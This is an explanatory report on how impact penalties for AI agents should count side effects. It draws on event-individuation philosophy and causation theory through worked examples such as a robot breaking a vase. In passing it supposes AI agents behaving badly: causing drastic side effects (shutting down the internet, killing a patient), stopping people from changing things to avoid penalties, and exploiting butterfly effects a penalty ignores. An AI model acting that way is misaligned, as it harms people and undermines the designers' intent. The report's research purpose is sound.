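# How impact measures for AI agents should individuate and count the outcomes they penalise

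## What an impact penalty charges for, and why it has to count

An impact penalty, or impact measure, is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that are not part of its task. For example, a robot might fetch a parcel as asked but flood the hallway on the way. Researchers have proposed a range of such penalties since 2015 and have tested them mostly in small simulated worlds. Every such penalty needs some way to distinguish one change from two, and designers often settle this without saying so when they choose which features of the world to represent.

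### The formula

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical signal. The program is the agent. At each time step it receives a state, which is a description of how its world stands. It chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that rises the better it does at its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume in addition a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The agent's total reward at each step is then

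r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, sₜ₊₁ is the state that actually follows, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state with which the designer compares it. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two states as a number, and the weight β sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of deviation. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) find that a formula with a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight covers most proposals in the literature, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field in much the same terms.

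Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the role of β with two cases. An agent whose objective is to get from A to B as fast as possible will break a vase on the shortest path, and one whose objective is to make an omelette will break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the agent's objective. A suitable β makes the penalty large enough to outweigh the little time saved by walking into the vase, but not large enough to outweigh the large reward for the omelette.

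Most designers measure an agent's impact by comparing the actual state with the one that would have come about had the agent done nothing. They don't use the starting state as the baseline because an agent penalised for any distance from it has a reason to stop other people from changing things too, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Designers disagree, though, about when the inaction should begin. What counts as doing nothing is also less clear than it sounds, since a robot that stops moving while it carries a heavy box is not being passive.

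A different problem with the deviation measure is that it depends on what the designer includes in the state. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan. If the designer records the position of the blades, the state of the room changes at every instant, but if the designer records only that the fan is on, the state doesn't change at all.

### Why not list the harms?

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein 2015, posted online in 2017) starts from the observation that harmless goals become dangerous when a powerful AI pursues them. Such an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of a patient's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. The standard fix is to add safety clauses to the goal, so that the AI must cure the cancer without killing anyone, imprisoning anyone or making people miserable. The list of clauses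 has to grow as the AI becomes able to do more.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed instead giving the AI the utility function U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is a penalty for impact of any kind and μ is a weight. They put an upper bound on u but none on R, so that no success at the task could outweigh an unlimited amount of disruption. To find μ, one could start with a value so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it step by step. They did not trust this procedure, because the AI might go from doing nothing to doing something dangerous in a single step.

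Amodei and colleagues reached a similar idea from everyday robotics. Their robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The designer can penalise knocking over the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. They doubted that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. They also saw reason to look for a general penalty because very different tasks have similar side effects. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

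Some recent work still uses lists. In *Learning What to Change*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) train a language-model tutor that keeps files, practice records and a profile for each student. They name five kinds of forbidden change, such as altering a protected file or recording the same attempt twice, and any one of them sets the reward for the whole episode to zero. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) relies on a list only in part. It compares each action with doing nothing, but only on components that a contract designates, such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties, and it leaves out whatever the agent can freely and instantly undo.

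A list is workable in these settings because whoever built the workspace knows which records it contains. General penalties are meant to work without that knowledge, but so far they have needed a good deal of other knowledge. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), existing impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require states that the agent can observe.

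### Every action changes everything

The fundamental challenge, as Armstrong and Levinstein call it, is that everything an agent does or fails to do physically affects the whole of the later world. Particles end up in different places, and the differences compound. A world in which someone switched the AI on must therefore differ everywhere from one in which nobody did, and increasingly so over time. It matters little, they remark, if the atoms that make up the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, but it matters a great deal if the AI eliminates humanity. A penalty that simply adds up physical differences is large in both cases, so the agent's best course is to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering the penalty's weight until the agent acts may let through real harms along with trivial differences. The penalty therefore needs a rule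 for which differences matter.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a thought experiment of Armstrong's against using physical size as the rule. In it, an AI works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years the planets will have strayed far from their present orbits. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison.

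A coarser description is more promising. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed one that sorts possible worlds into cells whose members count as equivalent. Victoria Krakovna said in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP that the description of the state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. It should record whether a vase is red or green if someone has a preference, but it can ignore where the vase's molecules are. Lindner and colleagues object that chaotic effects can also show up in coarse features, with the weather as the usual example. They add that an advanced agent may do better by revising how it describes the world, and the designer would then no longer control how fine the description is.

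Chaos is a problem even when everyone agrees that the outcome matters. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They do not want to call the breakfast high impact, since many other trivial events could have swung such a close vote, and they propose counting only changes that could have been predicted beforehand. Krakovna is less sure that there is a clean answer, because an agent could use these butterfly effects to pursue large goals if the penalty ignores them, but penalising them creates other odd incentives.

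She also conceded that a useful penalty probably cannot be neutral about human values. This seems right, and it means we should expect a counting rule to partly express what people care about, through the way the state is described. One could then object that it would be better to teach the agent human values directly and drop the penalty. Krakovna tentatively replies that a separate term for low impact is easier to inspect. Naiff and Goel add that people who disagree about whether an act is good can still agree that it is a big one.

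### One vase, four descriptions

Suppose a robot crossing a room knocks a vase of water off a shelf. Someone who walks in afterwards can truthfully report that the vase broke, that the room has no intact vase, that shards lie on the floor and that the carpet is wet. Are these one outcome or four?

The four reports can be true or false separately. If a guest had carried the vase out of the room, no intact vase would remain there, but nothing would have broken. If someone swept up the shards, the vase would still be broken. The carpet is wet only because somebody had filled the vase. But a single bump made all four reports true, and people would find it odd if the owner asked to be compensated four times.

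The robot's designer has to decide how to count outcomes, because the count can change what the robot does. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the room, loses 2 for taking the detour around the shelf, and loses 1 for each outcome the penalty counts. If the accident counts as one outcome, the direct route scores 9 and the detour 8, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. If the accident counts as four outcomes, the direct route scores 6, so the robot takes the detour.

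A designer who counts four outcomes where another counts one can correct for the difference by dividing β by four, but only if every mishap is split equally. Suppose there is another short route, on which the robot pulls out the plug of a freezer, and the designer has described that mishap in only one way. The penalty for the vase is then four times the penalty for the freezer at every value of β, so the robot will unplug the freezer rather than touch the vase. This happens because the designer described the vase mishap in more ways, although nobody decided that the vase matters more.

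At least three questions are mixed together here: which descriptions refer to the same outcome, how many outcomes there are, and how much of each the agent caused.

Even designers who work from a list of outcomes have to decide when two outcomes are the same. In Wang and colleagues' tutoring system, logging a learning event automatically updates the student's profile. Their checking program replays the automatic rules so that it does not count an update caused by a legitimate log entry as an unauthorised edit.

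The same number of actions can produce different numbers of outcomes. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, test agents in simulated apps where a write, such as a payment, returns an error that does not reveal whether it went through. An agent that resends the payment without checking has acted twice, whether or not the first payment went through. If it did, money has moved twice, and Lia and Dipta record a duplicate effect. If it did not, they record only an unverified retry.

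A rule about sameness alone doesn't settle the number of outcomes either, because someone still has to choose the unit. If a shelf holding a hundred vases falls, that can count as one collapse or a hundred breakages. Krakovna and colleagues criticise an earlier measure, which looks only at whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, for penalising one broken vase as much as a hundred. Wang and colleagues give their tutor partial credit for partly finished work, but the first forbidden change reduces the reward to zero, so a second adds no penalty. Amodei and colleagues found a related fault in empowerment, a measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry about its future state. Under this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit. A count also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice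 Channel* (2026) makes this point about total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two forecasts give to any one event. Two changes can have the same total variation even if one is a slight displacement and the other a catastrophe.

We can roughly estimate the agent's share of an outcome by comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent did nothing and attributing any difference to the agent. Suppose the robot breaks the vase a minute before a draught would have tipped it off the shelf. A comparison made immediately attributes the whole breakage to the robot, but one made after that minute may find no difference.

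Philosophers have long argued about this kind of counting, usually in terms of events and facts. An event is a particular happening with a place and a time, such as the breaking of this vase. A fact is what a true statement states, such as that the vase is broken. Counting facts tends to give four outcomes on the carpet, while counting events may give fewer, depending on how finely events are divided. Work on impact penalties seldom if ever discusses this dispute by name, so this report has to argue for the connection rather than cite a source for it.

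### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Philosophical argument can show what a rule for counting outcomes commits a designer to, and whether the rule gives conflicting verdicts on cases that seem alike. The size of the penalty for the vase has to be calculated. Once the designer has fixed the states and the deviation measure, we can calculate that penalty and how much it changes when someone adds the wet carpet to the description, but not whether the carpet belongs there.

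Experiments with simulated agents can catch mistakes in working out what a penalty favours. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised with Krakovna the objection that one could simply work this out from the penalty's formula, then answered it himself. He had once written down what her penalty would do in an example, and on rereading it he found that he was totally wrong, because he had missed something in the definition. Experiments can also mislead. Krakovna described a simulated restaurant in which a penalty for losing access to the starting state should have given the agent an incentive to push sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. The agent left the sushi alone, but only because the layout put the starting state out of reach whatever the agent did, which made the penalty constant.

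Records of how people and institutions count outcomes are relevant if a useful penalty has to draw on human preferences, because they show which changes people treat as one loss and which as several. They are weaker evidence of how a designer ought to count, since a court that counts one accident as two is deciding who owes what to whom, while a robot's designer wants to know which way the robot will go around the shelf.

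## When two descriptions name one event, and how facts differ

To decide whether the four reports about the broken vase describe one outcome or four, a designer needs a rule for when two descriptions refer to the same thing. Philosophers have argued over such rules since the 1950s, mostly to understand action, causation and the grammar of ordinary sentences. They were not thinking about impact penalties, so the applications to the robot below are not theirs.

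In *The Individuation of Events* (1969), Donald Davidson framed the problem as how to complete the sentence "if x and y are events, then x = y if and only if ____." This is easy for classes, which are the same if and only if they have the same members, but harder for events. In Davidson's example, a metal ball gets warmer and turns through 35 degrees during the same minute. Most people would probably say that two things happened to the ball, but that someone who speaks first of Caesar's death and then of Caesar's violent death is describing only one death. The best-known rules for when events are the same have trouble giving both answers.

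### Place and time, or causes and effects

W. V. O. Quine's rule is the coarsest. It defines an event as whatever fills some portion of space and time, so two events can never fill the same portion. John Lemmon suggested much the same in a comment on Davidson's work. Caesar's death and his violent death occupy the same place and time, so they are one event. Unfortunately, the rule also counts the ball's warming and its rotation as one event. Pianesi and Varzi (2000), in *Events and Event Talk*, repeat a stranger example of Davidson's, in which John swims the Hellespont, catches a cold and counts his blessings over exactly the same stretch of space and time. Quine's rule counts all three as one event.

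A follower of Quine can reply that rotating and warming are still two properties of the ball, and that only the event is single. Davidson saw something to be said for this. The warming is arguably just the sum of the motions of the ball's particles during that minute, and so is the rotation. But the two seemed to him to be different changes, and he proposed telling events apart by their causes and effects instead:

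x = y if and only if, for every event z, (z caused x ↔ z caused y) and (x caused z ↔ y caused z)

For Davidson, two descriptions name one event exactly when what they describe has the same causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) illustrates how this might work with a ball spinning on a hotplate. The hotplate makes the ball heat up but does not make it rotate. The heating warms the surroundings, and the rotation does not appear to. If so, the heating and the rotation are two events. Caesar's violent death seems to have had the same causes and effects as his death, so Davidson could count them as one event.

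He expected critics to call the rule circular, and replied that no identity sign appears to the right of "if and only if". That is true, but Sher, Wilson and Quine were among those who still called the rule circular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002). They objected that causes and effects are themselves events. To check whether the heating and the rotation have the same effects, we must ask about each of the other events in the world, which assumes that we can already tell those events apart.

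Davidson's rule can't settle by itself whether the ball's heating is its rotation. Someone who thinks it is will say that the rotation warmed the surroundings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nothing in the rule contradicts this, because the rule needs a separate account of what causes what. Davidson eventually gave it up and adopted Quine's, as Lombard reports in *Event Theory* (1996). Pianesi and Varzi suggest keeping it as part of what we mean by an event, without expecting it to work as a test. This seems right to me as far as it goes, since anyone already convinced that two changes differ in their effects must count them as two.

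### Objects and properties, or possible worlds

Jaegwon Kim defined an event as an object's having a property at a time. Two events are the same only if they have the same object, property and time. On this view, the ball's rotating and its heating are two events, because rotating and heating are different properties. But Caesar's death and his violent death are also two events, because dying and dying violently are different properties. Brutus's stabbing of Caesar, his violent stabbing of Caesar and his knifing of Caesar are likewise three events. Describing the same object differently does not create another event. Since Walter Scott was the author of *Waverley*, Kim accepts that Scott's death and the death of the author of *Waverley* are one event.

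Monroe Beardsley's rule in *Actions and Events* (1975) is close to Kim's, but it lets two descriptions name the same event when they differ only by an adverb. Beardsley required the same subject, the same place and time, and two properties from the same "modification set", such as reddening, reddening slowly and reddening in July. This gives two events for the ball and one for Caesar, as we wanted. But somebody has to decide which words belong in a set, for example whether shattering is a way of breaking or a property of its own.

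David Lewis, in *Events* (1986), defined events using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. He took an event to be the class of regions of space and time that it occupies, one from each world in which it occurs. Two events can fill the same region of our world if some other world has one without the other. Lewis imagined goblins, made of matter that passes through ours, who fight a battle in a room where philosophers are holding a conference. The conference could have gone ahead without the battle, so they are two events. Similarly, a ball that heats up while rotating could have heated up without rotating, so its heating and its rotation are two events.

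Lewis's theory is less clear about Caesar. There is a class of regions in which Caesar dies, and a smaller class in which he dies violently. If both classes are events, Caesar's death and his violent death are two events. But Lewis did not think that every such class is an event, and he admitted that he had no precise condition for deciding which are. The phrase "Caesar's violent death" might also refer to the same event as "Caesar's death" and describe it by its violence, which it could have lacked.

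Lewis objected to treating Kim's three ingredients as essential to an event. Suppose only one member of a firing squad, Ted, has live ammunition, but it could easily have been Ned instead. Lewis thought it at least unclear that Ned's shot would have been a different shooting, since we sometimes treat the people involved in an event as interchangeable. If Ted is essential to the shooting, however, Ned's would have to be a different one.

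### Facts, and whether Kim's events are facts

Caesar's death is an event that took place in Rome in 44 BCE. That Caesar died is a fact, and it is as much a fact elsewhere as in Rome, and as much a fact today as in that year. Zeno Vendler argued that English marks this difference in how it turns sentences into noun phrases. He called phrases like "the robot's breaking of the vase" perfect nominals. They behave like ordinary nouns and take adjectives, as in "the robot's sudden breaking of the vase". Dropping the "of" gives "the robot's breaking the vase", an imperfect nominal, which still behaves partly like a verb and can take an adverb, a past tense or a "not", as in "the robot's not breaking the vase". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perfect nominals normally stand for events, and imperfect nominals and that-clauses normally stand for facts.

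Facts are very fine-grained. The fact that Caesar died is different from the fact that he died violently, because he could have died without dying violently. Roderick Chisholm thought of events as much like facts, so he accepted that Caesar's death and Caesar's violent death are different events.

But facts can also be too coarse for counting. Davidson pointed out that "Doris capsized the canoe yesterday" is just as true if she capsized it a dozen times, because the sentence means only that she capsized it at least once. Similarly, "the robot broke a vase" states a single fact whether the robot broke one vase or a hundred. A designer who counts facts will therefore penalise one violent breakage twice and may penalise a hundred ordinary ones only once, depending on how someone worded the sentences.

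Jonathan Bennett and Lawrence Lombard both argued that what Kim says about events is true of facts instead. Bennett traced the mistake to confusing Vendler's two kinds of phrase, and to words such as "betrayal" that can stand for either an event or a fact. Kim's own wording gives some evidence for this. In a passage Davidson quotes, Kim says it is not at all absurd to distinguish "Brutus' killing Caesar" from "Brutus' stabbing Caesar". Both phrases lack the "of", so by Vendler's test they name facts, and nobody denies that the facts are different.

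Kim defended his view by arguing that explaining why Brutus killed Caesar differs from explaining why he stabbed him. Davidson replied that explanations depend on how we describe a thing as well as on the thing itself. Explaining why Scott died does not necessarily explain why the author of *Waverley* died, yet Kim counts only one death. I find this reply convincing against the argument from explanation, but it does not show that Kim's events are facts. They have dates, contain concrete objects, and stay the same when we call those objects by other names.

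Bennett also found a way to keep Kim's account of what events are while avoiding most of the multiplication of events. Suppose that Brutus's stabbing of Caesar consists in a relation between the two men. Kim assumed that this relation must be exactly the one the word "stabbing" expresses. Bennett saw no reason to assume this, since the word may describe the relation only in part. A fuller description might be "stabbing with a sharp knife, violently, and in such a way as to kill", and the full description of the killing might be the same. "The stabbing" and "the killing" would then name one event, and the same goes for "Caesar's death" and "Caesar's violent death".

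On this view, an event name leaves open how much detail the event has. Bennett concluded that such names have no fixed position between Quine's rule and Kim's, and that beyond a certain point the answer depends on "local context and unprincipled intuitions". Lombard objected that our talk about ordinary objects is also indeterminate, yet we can still have theories of objects. Pianesi and Varzi add that we could know the exact boundaries of what happened in the Senate and still not know whether two names for it name one event or two, so Bennett's problem differs from ordinary vagueness about where an event begins and ends.

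### The slingshot

So far facts have looked too numerous, but the slingshot, an argument Davidson adapted from Gottlob Frege, concludes that there is at most one. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Slingshot Argument* starts with any two true sentences. Here the first is "the vase broke" and the second is Davidson's example, "Nero fiddled". The notation ιx[…] means "the one thing x such that …".

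1. The vase broke.
2. ιx[x = Socrates and the vase broke] = ιx[x = Socrates]
3. ιx[x = Socrates and Nero fiddled] = ιx[x = Socrates]
4. Nero fiddled.

If the vase broke, the one thing that is Socrates and is such that the vase broke is Socrates, so the second line is true. If the vase did not break, nothing fits the description on the left, so the line is false. The first two lines are therefore true in the same circumstances, which makes them logically equivalent. The argument assumes that logically equivalent sentences state the same fact.

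We get from the second line to the third by replacing one description with another. Since the vase did break and Nero did fiddle, both descriptions refer to Socrates. This step relies on the assumption that exchanging two descriptions of the same thing does not change which fact a sentence states. The third line is logically equivalent to the fourth for the same reason that the first is equivalent to the second. All four lines therefore state the same fact, and since we could have started with any two true sentences, all true sentences state the same fact.

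Almost everyone who believes in facts thinks that something has gone wrong, but they disagree about where:

- John Searle, and also Jon Barwise and John Perry, deny that logically equivalent sentences must state the same fact.
- Barwise and Perry, Bennett and Herbert Hochberg deny that we can freely exchange descriptions. On Bertrand Russell's analysis, a sentence about "John's favourite philosopher" says that exactly one thing is John's favourite philosopher and then says something about it. A sentence that just names Socrates says nothing about John, so there is little temptation to think that the two state one fact.
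- Barry Taylor uses a narrower notion of logical equivalence, which leaves out the identity sign and the description operator. The first two lines are then not equivalent at all.

Stephen Neale weakened the slingshot's premises by starting from a version of Kurt Gödel's argument. According to *Facing Facts* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his result means that anyone who believes there are many facts must reject exchanging descriptions of the same thing, exchanging log equivalents, or both. In *Collapsing Arguments for Facts and Propositions*, Sobel (2008) places himself between Neale, who finds the slingshot of considerable interest, and Graham Oppy, who finds it of minimal interest. Davidson used the slingshot in *Causal Relations* to argue that causes are events and not facts.

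The slingshot argument shows a risk in trying to avoid double counting when setting a penalty. Suppose a designer lists the facts that the robot has changed, and merges two entries if they are logically equivalent or if they differ only in how they describe the same object. If she can apply both rules without restriction, she can merge the broken vase with a power cut in another city, even though both rules look sensible. The robot will then receive the same penalty for one as for both.

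She therefore has to restrict one of them, which may bring back some double counting. If she never merges equivalent entries, "the vase broke" and "the vase broke, and either it rained or it didn't" count as two facts. If she never exchanges descriptions, so do "the vase on the shelf broke" and "the owner's wedding present broke". Taylor's solution probably has the fewest drawbacks for her, since she could still remove the remark about the rain. In practice she would do better to fix a small vocabulary in advance and count only the sentences it allows.

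### One action or four?

Elizabeth Anscombe asked a similar question about actions. By moving his arm up and down, a man operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people living there. Has he performed four actions or one? *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer 1989) traces the debate about individuating events to this question. Pfeifer points out that the issue is whether each description has an action of its own or several descriptions can share one, rather than whether the total is one or four, since much else was going on at the pump.

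Davidson gave the example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He agreed with Anscombe that such a case involves one action with four descriptions. Alvin Goldman counted four actions. He thought of an action much as Kim thought of an event, so a different property makes a different action. Irving Thalberg called the two sides unifiers and multipliers.

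One of the multipliers' several arguments uses Davidson's own rule against him. Suppose Donald shoots Alvin dead. Donald's pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that his killing Alvin caused the gun to fire. The pulling and the killing then have different effects, so by Davidson's rule they can't be the same event. Anscombe replied that some true statements sound wrong because of the words we choose. It sounds equally wrong to say that the widow stabbed her husband, because she was not a widow when she did it, but the widow is the woman who stabbed him.

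A second argument relies on the word "by". We can say that John lit the room by flipping a switch, but not that he flipped the switch by lighting the room. Identity is symmetric, so according to Goldman the two actions are not identical. Anscombe's account of the pump suggests an answer. She held that the man's four descriptions are ordered, each related to the next as means to end. If "by" expresses this order, then it relates the descriptions and leaves open how many actions there are.

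Other multipliers argue that the stabbing and the killing of Caesar are two events because he could have survived the stabbing but not the killing. Pianesi and Varzi find two ways to read this. It may mean that nothing would deserve the name "killing" if Caesar survived it. That is true, but it concerns which events the name would fit in other circumstances. Or it may mean that the particular event we call the killing could not have happened without his death. Only someone who already believed that there were two events would accept that about the killing and deny it about the stabbing.

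The most difficult argument is about time. Davidson imagined someone poisoning the water tank of a spaceship while it is on Earth. The traveller drinks the water when he reaches Mars, and dies. If the pouring is the killing, the killing was over long before the victim died. Davidson accepted this. A man can become a grandfather after his own death without changing, and an action can likewise become a killing when the victim dies. Judith Jarvis Thomson preferred to say that a killing includes the death as a part. Pianesi and Varzi compare this dispute to one over whether "the pen" includes its cap, which we can settle without deciding anything about what exists.

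Davidson later analysed such sentences in a way that is more useful for penalties than the count of actions. He argued that "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" involves two events: something Arthur did, such as placing a bomb, and the destruction of the aeroplane, which it caused. The two may have happened at different times. He applied the same analysis to a large catapult that someone arms by turning a crank. The turning is fast and the arming is slow, which is puzzling if they are one event. In Davidson's analysis, the fast event is the action and the slow one is its effect, so he counts one action but two events.

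### Counting the vase

Three of the four reports describe the state of the room afterwards, so we have to restate them as changes before we can apply the event rules to the robot. The four changes are then the breaking of the vase, the room's loss of its intact vase, the scattering of shards over the floor and the wetting of the carpet. We also add a fifth report, that the vase broke violently, to see which rules increase the penalty when a report includes an adverb.

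| Rule | Four reports | With the adverb |
|---|---|---|
| Events: same place and time (Quine, Lemmon) | 3 | 3 |
| Events: same causes and effects (Davidson in 1969) | 3 | 3 |
| Events: same object, property and time (Kim) | 4 | 5 |
| Events: same subject, place, time and modification set (Beardsley) | 4 | 4 |
| Events: classes of regions across possible worlds (Lewis) | 3 or 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Events: the name leaves the detail open (Bennett) | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
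| Facts, if the slingshot fails | 4 | 5 |
| Actions (Anscombe, Davidson) | 1 | 1 |
| Actions (Goldman) | 4 | 5 |

Quine's rule gives three events. The loss of the room's intact vase and the breaking of the vase are one event because they happen at exactly the same place and time, while the shards and the water spread over different parts of the floor a moment later. Davidson's rule also gives three, if we assume that the loss is the breaking. The breaking causes the scattering and the wetting, and nothing causes itself, so the breaking differs from both. The scattering and the wetting differ from each other because only the wetting leaves a stain. For Kim and Beardsley, the loss is a fourth event because it happens to the room and not to the vase. On Lewis's theory it might be a fourth, because the room could have lost the vase without the vase breaking if a guest had carried it out. But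 Lewis would not necessarily count the class of regions in which the room loses its intact vase as an event.

I was surprised that no rule for counting events gives a count of one outcome here. The penalty is for what came of the bump, not for the bump itself, which is the action. We are inclined to say there was a single accident because the robot bumped the shelf only once. With the invented figures used earlier, three outcomes are enough to send the robot around the shelf, since the direct route then scores 7 and the detour 8. The robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase only if the designer counts outcomes the way Anscombe counted actions.

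Counting actions would be a poor way to measure impact, since a single action by a robot can black out a city or only knock over a cup.

The adverb can also change what the robot does. Suppose the penalty is 0.45 per outcome and the designer follows Kim. With four outcomes, the direct route scores 8.2, so the robot breaks the vase. If someone adds "violently" to the description, there are five outcomes and the direct route scores 7.75, so the robot takes the detour, even though nothing about the vase has changed. I think this is a good reason not to use Kim's rule with an unrestricted vocabulary, whatever its merits as metaphysics.

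### What the designer still has to choose

The philosophers who defend these event rules agree that calling the vase "the owner's wedding present" does not create another breaking. If a penalty rises when the designer adds a second name for the same object, the penalty is faulty and she should correct it.

Quine's and Kim's rules give different counts when changes happen together in one place. Suppose the robot leaves a vat of milk in the sun, and the milk warms and sours over the same hour. This is two events under Kim's rule but only one under Quine's, so under Quine's rule a penalty per event is no larger than if the milk had only warmed. Philosophers are unlikely to settle the matter soon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry revised in 2025, describes the question of identity rules as apparently undecided, and Baron-Schmitt (2020) describes events as straddling the realms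 of thing and fact and "eluding analysis". The designer can instead ask whether anyone minds the souring more than the warmth, but that is a question about what people value.

As with the shelf of a hundred vases, an identity rule alone would not tell the designer how many outcomes there were. Davidson remarked that we cannot say how many events have occurred since midnight, any more than we can say how many material objects are in a room. A chair is one object, but so is each of its legs. We can count only when we have chosen a kind of thing to count, such as pencils, rings of a bell or eclipses of the moon. The designer therefore has to decide whether to penalise breakages, spills or ruined carpets before any of these rules can help her avoid penalising the same one twice.

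## Hastened, replaced and omitted outcomes

Once a designer has chosen a kind of outcome to count, such as fires or breakages, she still has to determine which ones the agent caused. Under the simplest test, but-for dependence, the agent caused an outcome if it would not have occurred without the agent's actions. A penalty that compares the world with a baseline of inaction relies on much the same test. The result of the test depends on what we take the outcome to be.

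A well-known example comes from *Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987). Heavy rain falls on a forest in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. In June, lightning starts a forest fire. If it had not rained in April, the forest would have caught fire in May. Did the rain cause the fire?

Suppose an AI agent seeded clouds to fill a reservoir, and the rain delayed a forest fire from May to June. If the outcome is this particular fire, and a fire in May would have been a different one, then the outcome would not have occurred without the agent. The fact that the forest burned in June also depends on the agent. But the fact that the forest burned that year does not, because it would have burned anyway. If the designer subtracts a point for each outcome that depends on the agent, the agent loses a point for the fire or for its date, but not for the fact that the forest burned that year.

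Bennett thought it plainly wrong to say that the rain caused the fire. But the but-for test implies that it did if, as Lawrence Lombard had argued, an event could not have happened at any other time. Bennett concluded that we cannot accept both the test and Lombard's view. So far, the fact about the year seems the best choice.

### Why hastening seems different from delaying

Facts without a precise date give the wrong answer when an agent makes something happen sooner. In another of Bennett's examples, he falls onto a lamp at midnight and breaks it, but nothing he could have done would have kept the lamp whole for another year. The fact that the lamp broke within the year does not depend on his fall, yet his fall clearly caused the breakage. An impact measure that counted only such facts would not penalise a robot for breaking things that would have broken within the year anyway.

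Bennett argued that we generally treat whatever hastens an event as a cause of it, but not whatever delays it. If you know only that a movement of his affected when a stone fell from a wall, you can't tell whether people would say he caused the fall. Knowing whether he made it happen earlier or later would help. But some things that delay an event also cause it. For example, a massage both delays and causes a patient's death if it dislodges a blood clot that would have killed him within ten minutes, but starts another process that kills him two hours later.

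Bennett questions the view that delayers are causes and that it merely sounds odd to say so, and I think he is right. In his example, a nurse's therapy prevents a stroke one morning, but the patient has one a month later. Saying that the therapy caused the later stroke would suggest that the nurse did something bad, which may be why we avoid saying it. But Bennett asks why it would suggest this if "caused" meant only that the therapy affected the timing.

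The difference between hastening and delaying creates a contradiction for anyone who applies the but-for test to particular events. Bennett imagines standing on a wall that a wrecker's ball is demolishing, with a pebble in front of him:

- In the kick case, he kicks the pebble off the wall just before the ball reaches it. His kick hastened the fall, so it caused the fall. By the but-for test, this early fall would not have occurred without the kick.
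- In the push case, you push him so that he misses, and the ball knocks the pebble off a little later. Your push only delayed the fall, so it did not cause it. By the but-for test, this late fall would have occurred even without the push.

Bennett stipulates that without the kick things would have gone as in the push case, and that without the push they would have gone as in the kick case. The kick case then requires the early and late falls to be different events, because otherwise the fall would have occurred without the kick, but the push case requires them to be the same event.

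We could try to avoid the problem by saying that an actual event could have happened earlier but not later. Bennett objected that we also need to judge causes when we are deciding what to do, before we know which course of events will be the actual one. A planning AI agent is in this position, since it has to estimate the penalty for each action before it takes any of them.

Bennett's own account of "cause" is more helpful. He suggested that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time rather than later or never. L. A. Paul similarly proposed that an effect depends on a cause if, without the cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all.

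A designer could adapt this idea by counting facts about what has happened by a deadline, set at the time the outcome actually happened. Without the fall, the lamp would not have been broken by midnight, so the fall counts. The forest would have burned by the end of June with or without the rain, so the rain doesn't count. This gives both of Bennett's verdicts without requiring the designer to decide whether a fire in May would have been the same fire as the one in June.

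The designer still has to decide how to treat the end of May, when the forest is standing but would otherwise have burned. If she penalises every difference from the baseline, the agent loses reward for having saved the forest for a month. She can avoid this by penalising only losses, but then she has to specify that a burnt forest is a loss and a standing one is not.

### Fragile events

In Lewis's terms, the more fragile an event is, the less its timing and details could have varied without making it a different event. In his 1986 *Postscripts to "Causation"*, he argued that we have no settled standard of fragility, just as nobody has decided exactly where Silicon Valley ends. If a singer has laryngitis, we can say that the organisers should have postponed the performance, or that they should have cancelled it and scheduled another. Lewis thought neither description was the right one.

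It can seem attractive to treat all events as extremely fragile. On this view, an event that happened even slightly differently would have been a different event. Suppose eight members of a firing squad shoot a prisoner. Each can say that the prisoner would have died without his bullet. But seven bullets would presumably have killed the prisoner in a minutely different way. If that would have been a different death, each shot caused the death that actually occurred.

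Lewis objected that this makes almost everything a cause. Suppose a ninth soldier was too gentle to shoot. His bullet would also have made a minute difference to the death, so his not shooting counts as a cause of it. If Boddie eats a big dinner and then poisoned chocolates, the dinner slows the poison and slightly changes his death, but we would not normally say that the dinner killed him. Lewis concluded that we would need a double standard, strict enough to include each shot but lenient enough to exclude the dinner, and he did not know how it would work.

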